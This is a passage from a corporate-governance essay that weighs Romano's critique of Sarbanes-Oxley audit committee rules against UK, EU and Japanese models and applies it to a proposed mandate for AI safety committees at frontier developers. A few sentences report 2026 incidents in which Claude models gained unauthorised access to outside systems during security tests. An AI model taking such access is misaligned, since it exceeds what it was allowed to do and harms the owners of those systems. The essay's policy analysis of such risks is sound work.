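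Imposing a uniform rule also added only a modest burden, since most listed companies already had to have independent audit committees before the Act. Section 301 mainly removed boards' freedom to make exceptions. This limits both the harm Romano can attribute to the independence requirement and the benefit its supporters can claim.

### The cost of the committee and the cost of section 404

Most of the cost that companies complain about comes from section 404, the yearly assessment of internal controls, though critics often cite the cost of the whole Act against each part of it. A critical report from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, attributes most of the burden on small and mid-sized companies to section 404 (John and Marano, 2007, *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act*).

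Romano's section 404 figures come from a January 2004 survey by an association of financial executives, which asked companies what they expected to spend. Her figures on directors' pay come from a study of a small sample of companies.

| Cost | Small companies | Large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Section 404: consultants, software and extra audit fees | $222,200 each (revenue under $25 million) | $2.9 million each (revenue over $5 billion) |
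| Section 404: staff time | 1,150 hours | 35,000 hours |
| Pay of outside directors, per $1,000 of sales, 2001 to 2004 | Up from $7.25 to $9.76 | Up by $0.20 |

At the small companies' rate, a company with $25 million in sales would pay its outside directors about $63,000 a year more than before, less than a third of what it might spend on section 404. The $63,000 overstates the cost of section 301, because over the same period the exchanges began requiring independent majorities on whole boards, and directors everywhere had more work and more reason to fear lawsuits. Romano's article gives no figure for the audit committee alone.

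The section 404 figures have weaknesses too. Only ten small companies answered the survey, and some of the spending was a one-time expense of setting up systems. But *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of 120 papers, also found that the Act's direct costs were substantial and fell disproportionately on smaller companies. It found that these costs declined over time, partly because regulators changed how they applied the Act.

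Romano presents the section 404 figures as part of the cost of executive certification, one of the four mandates she examines. But making independent audit committees optional would not have saved companies any of that money. If the committee rule costs a listed company tens of thousands of dollars a year, weak evidence of a benefit may be enough to justify it, while the section 404 requirements need much better evidence.

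The main defence of the Act has a similar problem, since even a clear success for the whole Act would be weak evidence of what section 301 achieved. Coates (2007), in *The Goals and Promise of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, expects the Act to bring net benefits in the long term, but he regards the new regulator for audit firms as its most important part. He and Srinivasan found that people who work with company accounts reported benefits from the Act. The D&O Diary's *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014) summarises their review as finding that most of the critics' dire predictions did not come true, but that it is also hard to show the Act was beneficial overall.

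The argument over the Act's costs has continued, but little of it concerns audit committees. At a House subcommittee hearing in June 2025, Cunningham (2025) called for a reassessment of the Act, "especially of Section 404(b)", which requires the auditor's report on controls.

### Optional rules and laws that expire

Romano preferred to repeal the four mandates, which would return the subject to the states and the exchanges. Failing that, she would let companies opt out by a shareholder vote, so that small companies could drop rules that cost them too much while others kept the rules they found useful. She thought the SEC could allow this under its existing power to grant exemptions but doubted that it would. When the SEC defined independence, it had refused to exempt even trivial fees, although the Act let it exempt particular relationships.

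An opt-out works best where shareholders can judge the risk and will bear the loss. With accounting, shareholders bear the loss but often can't judge the risk, because they must rely on the accounts that the audit committee is supposed to protect when they vote on whether to relax it. If they have been misled about profits, they may see no need for the committee.

Romano proposes sunset clauses for laws passed in an emergency. Under such a clause, a law lapses on a set date unless Congress renews it. In one version, the SEC would review the mandates after three or four years, collect the relevant academic research and recommend whether to renew them. She suggests that an outside panel of academics, business people and investors could do the review instead, because an agency rarely wants to give up its powers. She concedes that fixed dates are inflexible and would add to Congress's workload.

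Romano later turned this into a general theory. Her essay *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* describes a pattern in major US financial laws. A crisis prompts Congress to act while information is scarce, so it adopts ready-made solutions that fit the problem badly. The flaws show as markets change, but checks and balances make the laws hard to repeal. Her 2005 article cites the Glass-Steagall Act, a New Deal banking law that Congress took more than sixty years to repeal. In *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*, Romano and Levin use evolutionary biology to argue for expiry dates.

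Stephen Bainbridge, another corporate law professor, also supported her criticism of mandates. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the 2008 banking crisis, required listed companies to have fully independent compensation committees, which set executives' pay. According to Davis (2015), Bainbridge called the Act a second round of quackery and argued that its governance mandates had no basis in empirical research.

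The history since 2002 only partly fits the theory. Coates and Srinivasan found that the Act had survived almost intact, as Romano would predict, but a law can also survive because it works tolerably well. Section 404 became cheaper to comply with because regulators adjusted it, without it having to expire. Sunset clauses also favor whoever wants a rule to end, because a Congress too divided to repeal bad laws easily would also struggle to renew good ones.

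### A mandate written after the AI incidents of 2026

If Congress required AI safety committees in response to the incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026, such as those in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, Romano's objection about evidence would apply much more strongly than it did in 2002. She had sixteen studies to count. Safety committees are only a few years old, and so few companies train frontier models that nobody could repeat Agrawal and Chadha's comparison of 159 pairs of companies. Waiting would not produce such studies, so a legislature would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as detailed investigations of accidents and near misses, or never act.

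Romano's complaint about ready-made solutions is also more serious for AI. Section 301 adapted audit committees, which companies already had, to the problem they were designed for, while a safety committee mandate would adapt the same model to a different problem. The Claude incidents arose partly from badly configured test environments, and a few directors who meet every month or two are unlikely to spot a wrong setting. They could ask who checks the settings and whether anyone has tested the checks, which might help, but a technical standard for test environments would address that cause more directly.

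The differences between companies matter more if the law covers small companies as well as large ones. Fan and Nguyen would require every AI startup to find three independent experts in AI safety, which is the kind of burden on small companies that Romano warns about. Three directors would be a trivial expense for a frontier developer that spends billions of dollars on computing.

Her argument is weakest for AI where it relies on shareholders. Romano judges the mandates by whether they benefit investors, who can sell their shares, vote for different directors or pay less for a badly run company. If an AI agent disables a hospital's computers, the patients have none of these options, and they never agreed to the developer's governance or had a chance to bargain over it. An opt-out would let shareholders waive a protection meant for other people and keep the profits from doing so. The four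 studies of company performance that she counts would also hardly matter for a safety committee.

The harm to outsiders also changes how much evidence a legislature should demand. In a hypothetical case, a safety committee costs a developer $2 million a year, and an accident would do $10 billion of damage to people outside the company. The committee would be worth its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of that accident by 0.02 percentage points, a change too small for any study to detect. But the same calculation could be used to justify almost any cheap rule, including a useless one. It also ignores the possibility that a committee could increase the risk, if engineers or regulators become less careful because it has approved a model. Harm to outsiders is a good reason to regulate AI companies, but a legislature still needs some reason to think that a committee would reduce that harm.

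A review date makes sense for an untried design, provided the review has evidence to examine. Serious accidents are rare, so three or four years without one would reveal little. The law would need to require committees to record warnings, near misses and refusals from the start. An outside panel could then compare the few existing committees in detail. Automatic expiry is harder to defend. By the renewal date, the public will probably be paying less attention, but companies will still want to avoid the rule, and the people at risk are too scattered to lobby for it. Congress could instead let the detailed rules on membership and procedure expire, but keep the underlying duty to have directors oversee safety in force until Congress votes to repeal it.

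Exemptions could fix a narrower problem. Experts in AI safety are few, and many have worked for a developer or taken fees from one, so a rule as strict as the SEC's fee test could exclude many of the people a safety committee needs. A regulator, rather than the company's own board, could allow a particular small or past tie and publish its reasons. Blanket exemptions for small companies make less sense than they do in accounting, because a developer's revenue is a poor guide to how much damage its model could do.

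## Mandatory rules and comply-or-explain codes

The United Kingdom has long used something close to the optional rules Romano wanted. Companies listed there can depart from the national governance code, including its audit committee provisions, if they publish their reasons. The European Union and Japan require audit oversight by law but leave some of the design to national governments or companies.

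### Three kinds of rule

Under a mandatory rule such as section 301, the exchange punishes a company that breaks the rule, whatever its reasons. Nobody has to judge the company's explanation, but the rule has to suit nearly every company it covers.

Under a comply-or-explain rule, a company must follow the standard or say publicly why it does not. The UK Listing Rules require companies to disclose any departure from the standard and give reasons for it, according to Mondaq's *Corporate reporting FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting*. A regulator can therefore act against a company that gives no reasons, but it leaves shareholders to decide whether the reasons are good. Shareholders can sell their shares, vote against directors or complain in private. The system depends on shareholders reading the explanations and acting on bad ones.

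The third kind is a mandatory rule with options. The legislature decides in advance which alternatives are acceptable, and a member state or a company picks one. A company that uses an option usually doesn't have to explain its choice, so nobody can punish it for a bad explanation. If an option is poor, only the legislature can fix it.

### The UK code

The UK's approach began with a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury, which reported in 1992 after several large companies had failed with little warning in their accounts. Its code called for an audit committee of at least three non-executive directors. The Combined Code of 1998 added that most of them should be independent. After Enron, a group under Sir Robert Smith wrote new guidance, and the 2003 version of the code called for wholly independent committees with at least one member who had recent financial experience. Within about a year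 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the UK had matched the Act's standard of independence and set a stricter one for expertise, without a statute.

The current code dates from 2024 and keeps that standard, though smaller companies may have two members instead of three. It applies to financial years from 1 January 2025. It also introduces a minimum standard for audit committees, written by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees UK accounting and governance standards. The FRC says companies must follow the minimum standard or explain why they haven't.

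The FRC's standard, *Audit Committees and the External Audit*, gives the committee less power over the auditor than section 301 does. The committee runs the tender, negotiates the fee and offers the board two candidates, with reasons for preferring one. The board can reject its advice, but the annual report must then give both sides' reasons. The standard also suggests that committees collect evidence of when the auditor challenged management and what happened next. This record would help an outsider judge whether oversight was substantive or ceremonial.

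The FRC wrote the standard in 2023 expecting it to become law. FRC's *Feedback Statement and Impact Assessment* explains that, after the construction company Carillion collapsed in January 2018, the government planned a new regulator with power to set minimum requirements for audit committees. The plan would also have brought some large private firms under the stricter audit regime for public-interest companies, according to Grogan-Fenn's *Regulation Regression* (2026). On 20 January 2026 the government dropped its audit reform bill. The minister's reasons were that the measures would have raised costs for businesses and that audits had improved since Carillion, according to *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026) by ICAEW, the accountants' professional body. He still promised to put the FRC on a statutory footing when parliamentary time allowed.

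By late 2026 the government was working on lighter reporting instead. It consulted on simplifying company reports until 30 November, according to Travers Smith's *Quarterly Listed Company Update* (2026). The minimum standard therefore still applies on a comply-or-explain basis, as does Provision 29 of the code. Provision 29 asks boards to declare each year whether their main internal controls work, and it covers financial years starting from January 2026. Macfarlanes, a law firm, calls it the UK's answer to Sarbanes-Oxley.

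### Compliance and the quality of explanations

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, studied 245 large non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004 and found rising compliance but many stock explanations for non-compliance. An earlier version, *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005), compared each company's annual reports with eight provisions of the code. Fewer than 10% of companies met all eight in 1998, and 56% did in 2004.

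They then sorted the explanations for departures into specific ones, which gave facts about the company that a reader could check, and general ones, which only asserted that the arrangement was fine. GlaxoSmithKline, for instance, argued that longer contracts for its executives helped protect its intellectual property, while Rentokil Initial said only that its long contracts were in the company's best interests. Roughly two in ten departures came with a specific explanation, six with a general one and two with none. Giving no explanation broke even the letter of the code.

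Shareholders don't seem to have pressed companies for better explanations. Most companies repeated the same explanation every year until they switched to compliance, so whatever pressure they felt was to comply. The supermarket chain Wm Morrison had no audit committee and no non-executive directors, and explained in its report that the whole board monitored the controls. Investors tolerated this while profits were good. In July 2004, after buying its rival Safeway, Morrison issued its first profit warning, and three more followed. It appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by that September.

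Faure-Grimaud and colleagues also found that companies that neither complied nor gave specific reasons had share returns more than 12 percentage points a year lower than similar companies that did one or the other. They conclude that investors had overlooked a useful warning sign. The gap is too large to attribute to governance alone. Badly run companies may simply write bad explanations, and the comparison didn't adjust for momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep rising.

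Comply-or-explain worked better for audit committees than for most other parts of the code. Companies explained more than 90% of their departures from the provision on audit committee membership, though most of those explanations were general. The study judges where flexibility is useful by comparing the number of specific explanations, which it treats as good uses of that flexibility, with the number of unexplained departures, which it treats as bad ones. On this test, audit committee membership was one of the two provisions where flexibility was most useful. The case for a mandatory rule was stronger for the minimum number of non-executive directors on the board, which over 95% of companies already met. The test counts any specific explanation as good, whether or not the reason was sound, and does not account for how much damage a bad exception could do.

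More recent FRC figures cover the whole code. *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'* (Hinks, 2015) reports that 94% of companies complied with all provisions, or all but one or two, in 2014. In the FRC's yearly review of 100 companies, 28% reported a departure in 2024, 25% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, according to Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026). The law firm Ashurst reports that audit committee composition was among the most common departures in the 2025 review.

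The jump in 2026 is probably real, since two random samples of 100 would differ by that much only about 3% of the time if the underlying rate had not changed. It doesn't necessarily mean that governance got worse, because some of the extra departures may come from companies admitting what they used to hide or adjusting to a new version of the code. FRC (2026) says that investors and their advisers treat any departure with suspicion, so companies claim full compliance even where another arrangement would serve shareholders better.

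FRC (2025) found companies' explanations increasingly clear and specific, but a year later the FRC thought their quality could improve, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026). Every larger company in the 2026 sample mentioned the minimum standard for audit committees, but many said only that they had complied, without describing what the committee did differently. Comply or explain has been good at getting companies to set up audit committees, but much less helpful to outsiders trying to judge what those committees do.

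### The EU mandate and its exceptions

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/43/EC* (2006), in the version in force from March 2026, requires every public-interest entity to have an audit committee. These entities include companies listed on a regulated market, banks and insurers whether listed or not, and any others that a member state designates because of their business, size or number of employees. A member state could in principle designate a large AI company, but the committee would oversee the company's accounts, not its models.

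In 2006 the European Parliament and Council required only one member who was independent and understood accounting or auditing. Since an amendment in 2014, article 39 has required an independent majority and an independent chair. At least one member must be competent in accounting or auditing, and the members together must know the company's industry. US law has no such industry requirement, though one would matter a great deal for AI.

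Member states can grant generous exceptions. They may waive the independence rules if every committee member also sits on the company's board, as is normal in the US and the UK. They may let the whole board do the committee's work at smaller companies, or accept another body with equivalent functions. They may also exempt companies that exist only to issue asset-backed securities, but these companies must explain publicly why they think a committee is inappropriate, as they would under a comply-or-explain code.

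Shareholders normally appoint the auditor on the committee's recommendation, but the directive also protects auditors in ways that don't depend on the committee. The company may dismiss an auditor only on proper grounds, which don't include a disagreement about accounting treatment. When an auditor leaves early, both the company and the auditor must give the audit regulator their reasons. An AI law could protect outside evaluators of models in the same way, even if the safety committee were weak.

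The UK, then an EU member state, wrote the directive's basic requirements into its financial regulator's rules in 2008. Its code has since supplemented a compulsory minimum, so the UK's experience is a poor guide to what a purely voluntary code would achieve.

### Japan's choice of structures and the Toshiba scandal

Japanese company law lets large listed companies choose among three structures:

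- **Board of statutory auditors.** Shareholders elect at least three auditors (*kansayaku*), at least half of them from outside the company. They attend board meetings but have no vote.
- **Three committees.** Since 2003 a company may instead have audit, nomination and pay committees, each with a majority of outside directors.
- **Audit and supervisory committee.** Since May 2015 a company may have a single committee of directors, most of them outsiders, without the other two.

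Few companies have chosen the three-committee structure, probably because it gives outsiders control over nominations and executive pay. The table compares the structure's audit committee with those in the US, the UK and the EU.

| Rule | Independent members | Financial expertise | If a company wants something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 301 | All | Company discloses whether it has an expert | It risks delisting |
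| UK code | All | At least one member | It publishes reasons for shareholders to judge |
| EU, article 39 | Majority and chair | At least one member | It needs an exception from its member state |
| Japan, three committees | Majority from outside | No legal requirement | It chooses another structure |

Toshiba, an electronics and engineering group, adopted the three-committee structure in 2003, as soon as the law allowed, and earned a reputation for good governance. In July 2015 an outside investigation committee reported that Toshiba had overstated its pre-tax profits by about ¥152 billion since 2008. Successive chief executives had set profit targets that divisions could meet only by postponing losses or booking profits early. The chief executive and two of his predecessors resigned.

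Most members of Toshiba's audit committee were outside directors, as the law required. But its chairman was a former chief financial officer of the company, so he was overseeing accounts from his own time in that job. The outside members had little expertise in accounting. An inside member repeatedly urged the chairman to examine the accounts of the personal computer business, but the chairman did not pursue the matter.

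Toshiba's structure had an obvious gap, although people often cite the case to show that good structures achieve nothing. Section 301, with the exchanges' look-back periods, would have kept the chairman off the committee. Article 39 would have required an independent chair unless the member state had waived the rule, and the UK code would have required Toshiba to explain the arrangement. The case is therefore stronger evidence against requiring only a majority of outsiders than against requiring full independence. It also fits poorly with Klein's draft finding that a majority is enough. However, a stricter rule would have removed the only member who pressed for answers and left outsiders who could not easily follow the accounts.

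### Safety frameworks that developers write themselves

Much current AI regulation resembles comply or explain. Several US state laws, for example, require large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 offers them one way to meet those duties. Providers may show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

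The part of the code on serious risks is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, whose lead drafters expected it to concern only 5 to 15 companies. A company that signs up works through these steps:

1. It writes a safety framework, including its own criteria for when a model's risks are acceptable.
2. It tests the model and compares the results with those criteria, allowing a safety margin.
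3. It goes ahead with development, release or internal use only if it finds the risks acceptable.
4. It sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes how the company made it.
5. It publishes a summary where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

On security, the chapter is even closer to the UK model. It lists protective measures, and a company that departs from one must use an alternative that achieves the same aim and justify it in the report. In the rest of the chapter, an AI developer writes many of the criteria by which it will judge itself, whereas a UK company explains its departures from a standard written by the FRC. A developer with lax criteria could follow its framework perfectly and have nothing to explain, unless the AI Office objects to the criteria.

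The chapter also requires signatories to define who is responsible for serious risks at every level of the company. They can treat this requirement as met if they adopt the following arrangement. A board committee, such as the risk or audit committee, or a separate independent body oversees how the company manages these risks. Executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitors them. Someone such as the head of internal audit advises the board or the independent body on whether the whole system is adequate. A small or medium-sized company may give the oversight role to a single director. Boards must also ensure that the people in these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

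The chapter's mandate is weaker than section 301's. It sets no test of independence or expertise for the directors on the committee, doesn't give them the right to choose the outside evaluators, and doesn't require their approval before a release. Its strongest feature is that it separates the executives who build models from the executive who monitors the risks, which section 301 doesn't do. The UK record suggests that many companies will settle for stock language, and templates are already available. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes a ready-made section on risk responsibilities.

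The biggest difference from the UK is that the AI Office judges the company's reasons. The office can request information and evaluate models itself, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules, including through recalls. It also receives the company's report almost entirely unredacted, while investors and the public may see only a summary. How well it can use those reports depends on its staff, and the chapter's lead drafters urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

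### Whether investors would punish a bad explanation

Morrison's shareholders waited for a profit warning even though their own money was at stake. When an AI model harms other people, a developer's shareholders lose only what courts, regulators and customers make the company pay. If, for example, an accident would cost outsiders $10 billion and the developer would have to pay $1 billion of it, shareholders who cared only about returns would support about a tenth of the spending on precautions that outsiders would want.

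Large index funds are a partial exception. They own shares in most big companies, so they lose money if one developer's model disrupts the others. This gives them a reason to demand precautions that the developer's other shareholders would skip, but only against harm to other companies they own.

UK companies already report on AI mainly for investors. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 68 of the 100 companies in the FRC's 2026 review considered AI somewhere in their risk reporting, for instance as something that could worsen cyberattacks on them. Such disclosures are useful to shareholders but contain little about harm the companies might do to others.

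The UK will soon test comply-or-explain in a case closer to AI safety, since much of the damage from a company's emissions falls on people who own none of its shares. According to Mondaq's *Corporate Law Update*, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK listings, first proposed making its new climate disclosures mandatory, but in September 2026 it put all its new sustainability disclosures on a comply-or-explain basis. The first reports are due in 2028, so nobody yet knows whether investors will challenge weak explanations.

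A law on AI safety committees should not wait for that result or depend on it. It could require a committee with an independent chair, and let a developer justify departures from the other rules to a regulator that has seen the test results. This would keep some of the flexibility that UK companies used well in designing their audit committees, and the regulator would judge the explanations on behalf of the people at risk. It would work only if the regulator had enough technical staff to tell a good reason from a stock one and could order the company to change its committee.

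## Which AI companies a board mandate can reach

Section 301 binds only listed companies, so a safety committee rule on the same model would not have covered OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the start of 2026. By December, Anthropic and xAI had reached the stock market, so the rule would have covered them but not OpenAI.

### Listed, private and foreign developers

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). xAI is now part of a listed group because it merged with SpaceX in February, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and SpaceX went public in June. Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, and Meta develops its own models. Alphabet and Meta have both traded on Nasdaq for years.

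OpenAI filed for a public offering in June and planned to list in 2026, but now aims for the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). Its annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $50 billion at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). OpenAI also plans to borrow on the debt market. Listing bonds on an exchange would bring the company under Section 301, but most corporate bonds trade elsewhere.

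| Developer | Status in December 2026 | Board that must have an audit committee under section 301 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026 | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | Unit of a listed group | Alphabet |
| Meta | Listed | Meta |
| xAI | Unit of a group listed since June 2026 | SpaceX |
| OpenAI | Private | None |
| Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist | Private | None |
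| DeepSeek | Private, Chinese | None |
| Alibaba | Chinese, listed in Hong Kong and New York | Alibaba, with concessions for foreign companies |

Foreign developers are therefore not all out of reach, but most of them have no US listing to lose.

### Where a committee would sit in a group

In a listed group, section 301 applies to the company whose shares trade. Alphabet's audit committee oversees accounts that include Google DeepMind's, and DeepMind needs no committee of its own.

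The parent's board is the better place for an AI safety committee, provided the committee can deal directly with the subsidiary's staff. Its members could question the executives who control the budget, though at Alphabet or SpaceX they would also have an advertising or rocket business to oversee. A committee of the subsidiary's board would be closer to the researchers, but a parent that owns the whole subsidiary can replace the subsidiary's directors at will, including any who refuse to approve a release.

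OpenAI's safety committee sits in the non-profit foundation that controls the commercial company. Its chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Section 301 requires audit committee members to sit on the listed company's own board. If a safety law copied that rule and OpenAI listed its commercial company, Kolter would have to join the commercial board or leave the committee. A safety law should accept a committee at a parent organization if that committee has real power over the developer.

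### Banks as a precedent

Congress can require a board committee at a private company, as it did in the 1991 banking law, FDICIA. The requirement applies to federally insured banks above a size set by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which rose from $500 million to $1 billion in assets in January 2026. Every member of the audit committee must be an outside director, and a majority must be independent of management. At banks with $5 billion or more, all must be independent. The largest banks' committees must also include members with banking or financial experience, have access to their own lawyers, and exclude the bank's large customers.

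FDICIA lets a bank rely on its holding company to perform these functions if the bank has less than $5 billion in assets or a good rating from its supervisors.

The reason for the bank rule also fits AI better than the reason for section 301. When an insured bank fails, the loss falls partly on the insurance fund as well as on shareholders, so Congress had grounds to regulate private banks as well as listed ones. But banks need deposit insurance and accept government examiners in return for it. AI developers receive no comparable benefit that a regulator could withdraw, so Congress would have to enforce a committee rule with fines or orders. It would also need another measure of size, because no single figure does for an AI company what assets do for a bank, which is to give a rough idea of how much its failure could cost.

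### Four other triggers

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the usual starting point for deciding which companies a rule covers. The California and New York laws and the FRONTIER Act all set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs almost $140 million. A committee rule based on compute would therefore not need a revenue threshold to protect small businesses.

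A compute threshold misses efficient developers. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, came close to the best American models of the time. It used 37 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training, to process each token, or piece of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard estimate is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

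That is about one thirtieth of the threshold. As training methods improve, more developers will be able to build dangerous models below the threshold. Yet the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the official in charge raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If the official could lower it, or designate companies whose models show dangerous capabilities in tests, the mandate would reach many of these developers.

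Revenue does not directly measure how dangerous a company's models are. Safe Superintelligence had no product when investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025, and it could train a powerful model without selling anything. Revenue can also grow quickly. Anthropic's rose from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same months of 2026 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company growing this fast could stay in a lower tier for months after outgrowing it.

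The FRONTIER Act sets thresholds for both revenue and spending on AI development, and checks each month whether a developer has crossed them over the previous 36 months. A developer moves up a tier only if it crosses both. A laboratory that had spent $10 billion and earned nothing would have to publish reports about its models and report serious incidents, but it would not need a published safety framework or a yearly audit. A rule requiring safety committees should cover developers that cross either threshold.

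A third option is to require a committee at any developer that sells to the federal government. This would be fairly easy to introduce, because the government can set terms for its suppliers. But developers can do without government customers, and the government can drop a supplier. Moran notes that Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over military use earlier in 2026. If a dispute like that ended a company's contracts, the requirement would no longer apply to it. The requirement also wouldn't cover Safe Superintelligence, which has nothing to sell.

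A licence requirement could reach both private and foreign companies. No US statute requires a licence for frontier models, but in June 2026 the Trump administration restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the advocacy group ARI, calls this a de facto licensing scheme. A licence to release models would not cover companies that only use their models internally, or accidents before release, such as the Claude incidents during security tests. A licence to train models would cover both. Congress is unlikely to create one just to obtain a board committee, but if it did so for other reasons, it could easily add a committee as a condition.

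### What current laws and bills require

Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that California's law, SB 53, has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The table compares the thresholds in the California and New York laws with those in the FRONTIER Act and the banking law. All the AI thresholds count affiliates, meaning companies under common control.

| Law or bill | Who has the main duties | Board committee |
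|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million a year | Not required |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Not required |
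| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier | The same, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Not required |
| FDICIA | Insured banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Required |

Illinois's SB 315 seems to have a similar focus. Rep. Trahan's office groups it with the other two as closely related frontier safety laws that the federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports would displace.

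California's whistleblower rules are its closest match to section 301. A large developer must give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers and share those reports with its officers and directors every quarter. But the directors who receive them don't have to be independent or form a committee.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain the "internal governance practices" they use to carry out their safety frameworks. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety work, including their governance. The assessor could criticise a company for having no independent safety committee, but the bill doesn't require it to do so.

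The bill offers a better penalty than delisting. According to Rep. Trahan's office, a developer could pay up to $1 million per violation per day, whether or not it had listed shares. Anthropic took in about $120 million a day in the first nine months of 2026, so the fine would not threaten its survival. Like the threat of delisting, it would probably lead a company to fill a vacant committee seat, but it would be a weak deterrent if the committee opposed a profitable release.

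### The federal bills in December 2026

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft, and on 23 July they introduced its frontier safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The draft covered frontier-model developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, which would have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the pieces of the draft could be ready for a combined floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

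Those plans changed in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed lapse in early January. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and it would add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety rules, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

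Other members of Congress have focused on the technology itself. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain ways to shut down their systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). As WLRN describes them, neither proposal involves a board committee.

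The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. A state law requiring a committee of directors arguably falls outside all three subjects, so the Act might not have blocked it. But a developer could have challenged any part that required the committee to commission safety audits.

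### Which state governs a company's board

A US company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts apply the law of that state to the relations between a company, its directors and its shareholders. This keeps companies from facing conflicting rules on matters such as who may sit on the board. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, but both are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs their boards. SpaceX is a Texas corporation. If only California enacted Fan and Nguyen's proposal, the law would not apply to any of these three companies' boards.

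California has tried to regulate the boards of companies incorporated in other states. A 2018 law required listed companies with their main offices in California, including those incorporated elsewhere, to appoint women as directors. A 2020 law also required them to appoint directors from underrepresented communities. State trial courts struck down both laws in 2022, and a federal court ruled against the second in 2023.

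Some challengers also invoked the internal affairs doctrine, but these rulings struck down the diversity laws on equal-treatment grounds, because the laws classified people by sex, race or sexual orientation. A safety committee rule would not do that, so it could survive that objection. But it would still raise the question of whether California can dictate who governs a Delaware company, which the rulings did not settle.

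Delaware's highest court would probably not let California require a safety committee at a company incorporated in Delaware. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), it refused to apply a California statute on shareholder voting to a Delaware company that did much of its business in California. California's courts have been more flexible. In *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), an appeals court let the former chief executive of a Delaware company sue under California law. He claimed that the company had forced him out for raising concerns about possible crimes, and the court thought this involved public interests beyond the company's internal governance. California could make a similar argument about AI safety, but the membership of a board committee is much more clearly a matter of internal governance than the dismissal of a whistleblower.

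It would be safer for California to regulate what developers do in the state. SB 53 already applies to developers wherever they are incorporated, because it governs their safety practices and disclosures. A state could require someone independent of management to review a model's safety tests before the developer offers the model to residents. It could accept a board committee as one way to comply, though some developers would then choose another.

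California has also influenced OpenAI's safety committee by agreement. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a memorandum with the state's attorney general that gave the committee explicit authority to halt releases, according to Stokel-Walker. The attorney general had leverage because he supervises charities and OpenAI had a non-profit parent. He would not have that leverage over a developer that had always been an ordinary company.

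### How companies could avoid a mandate

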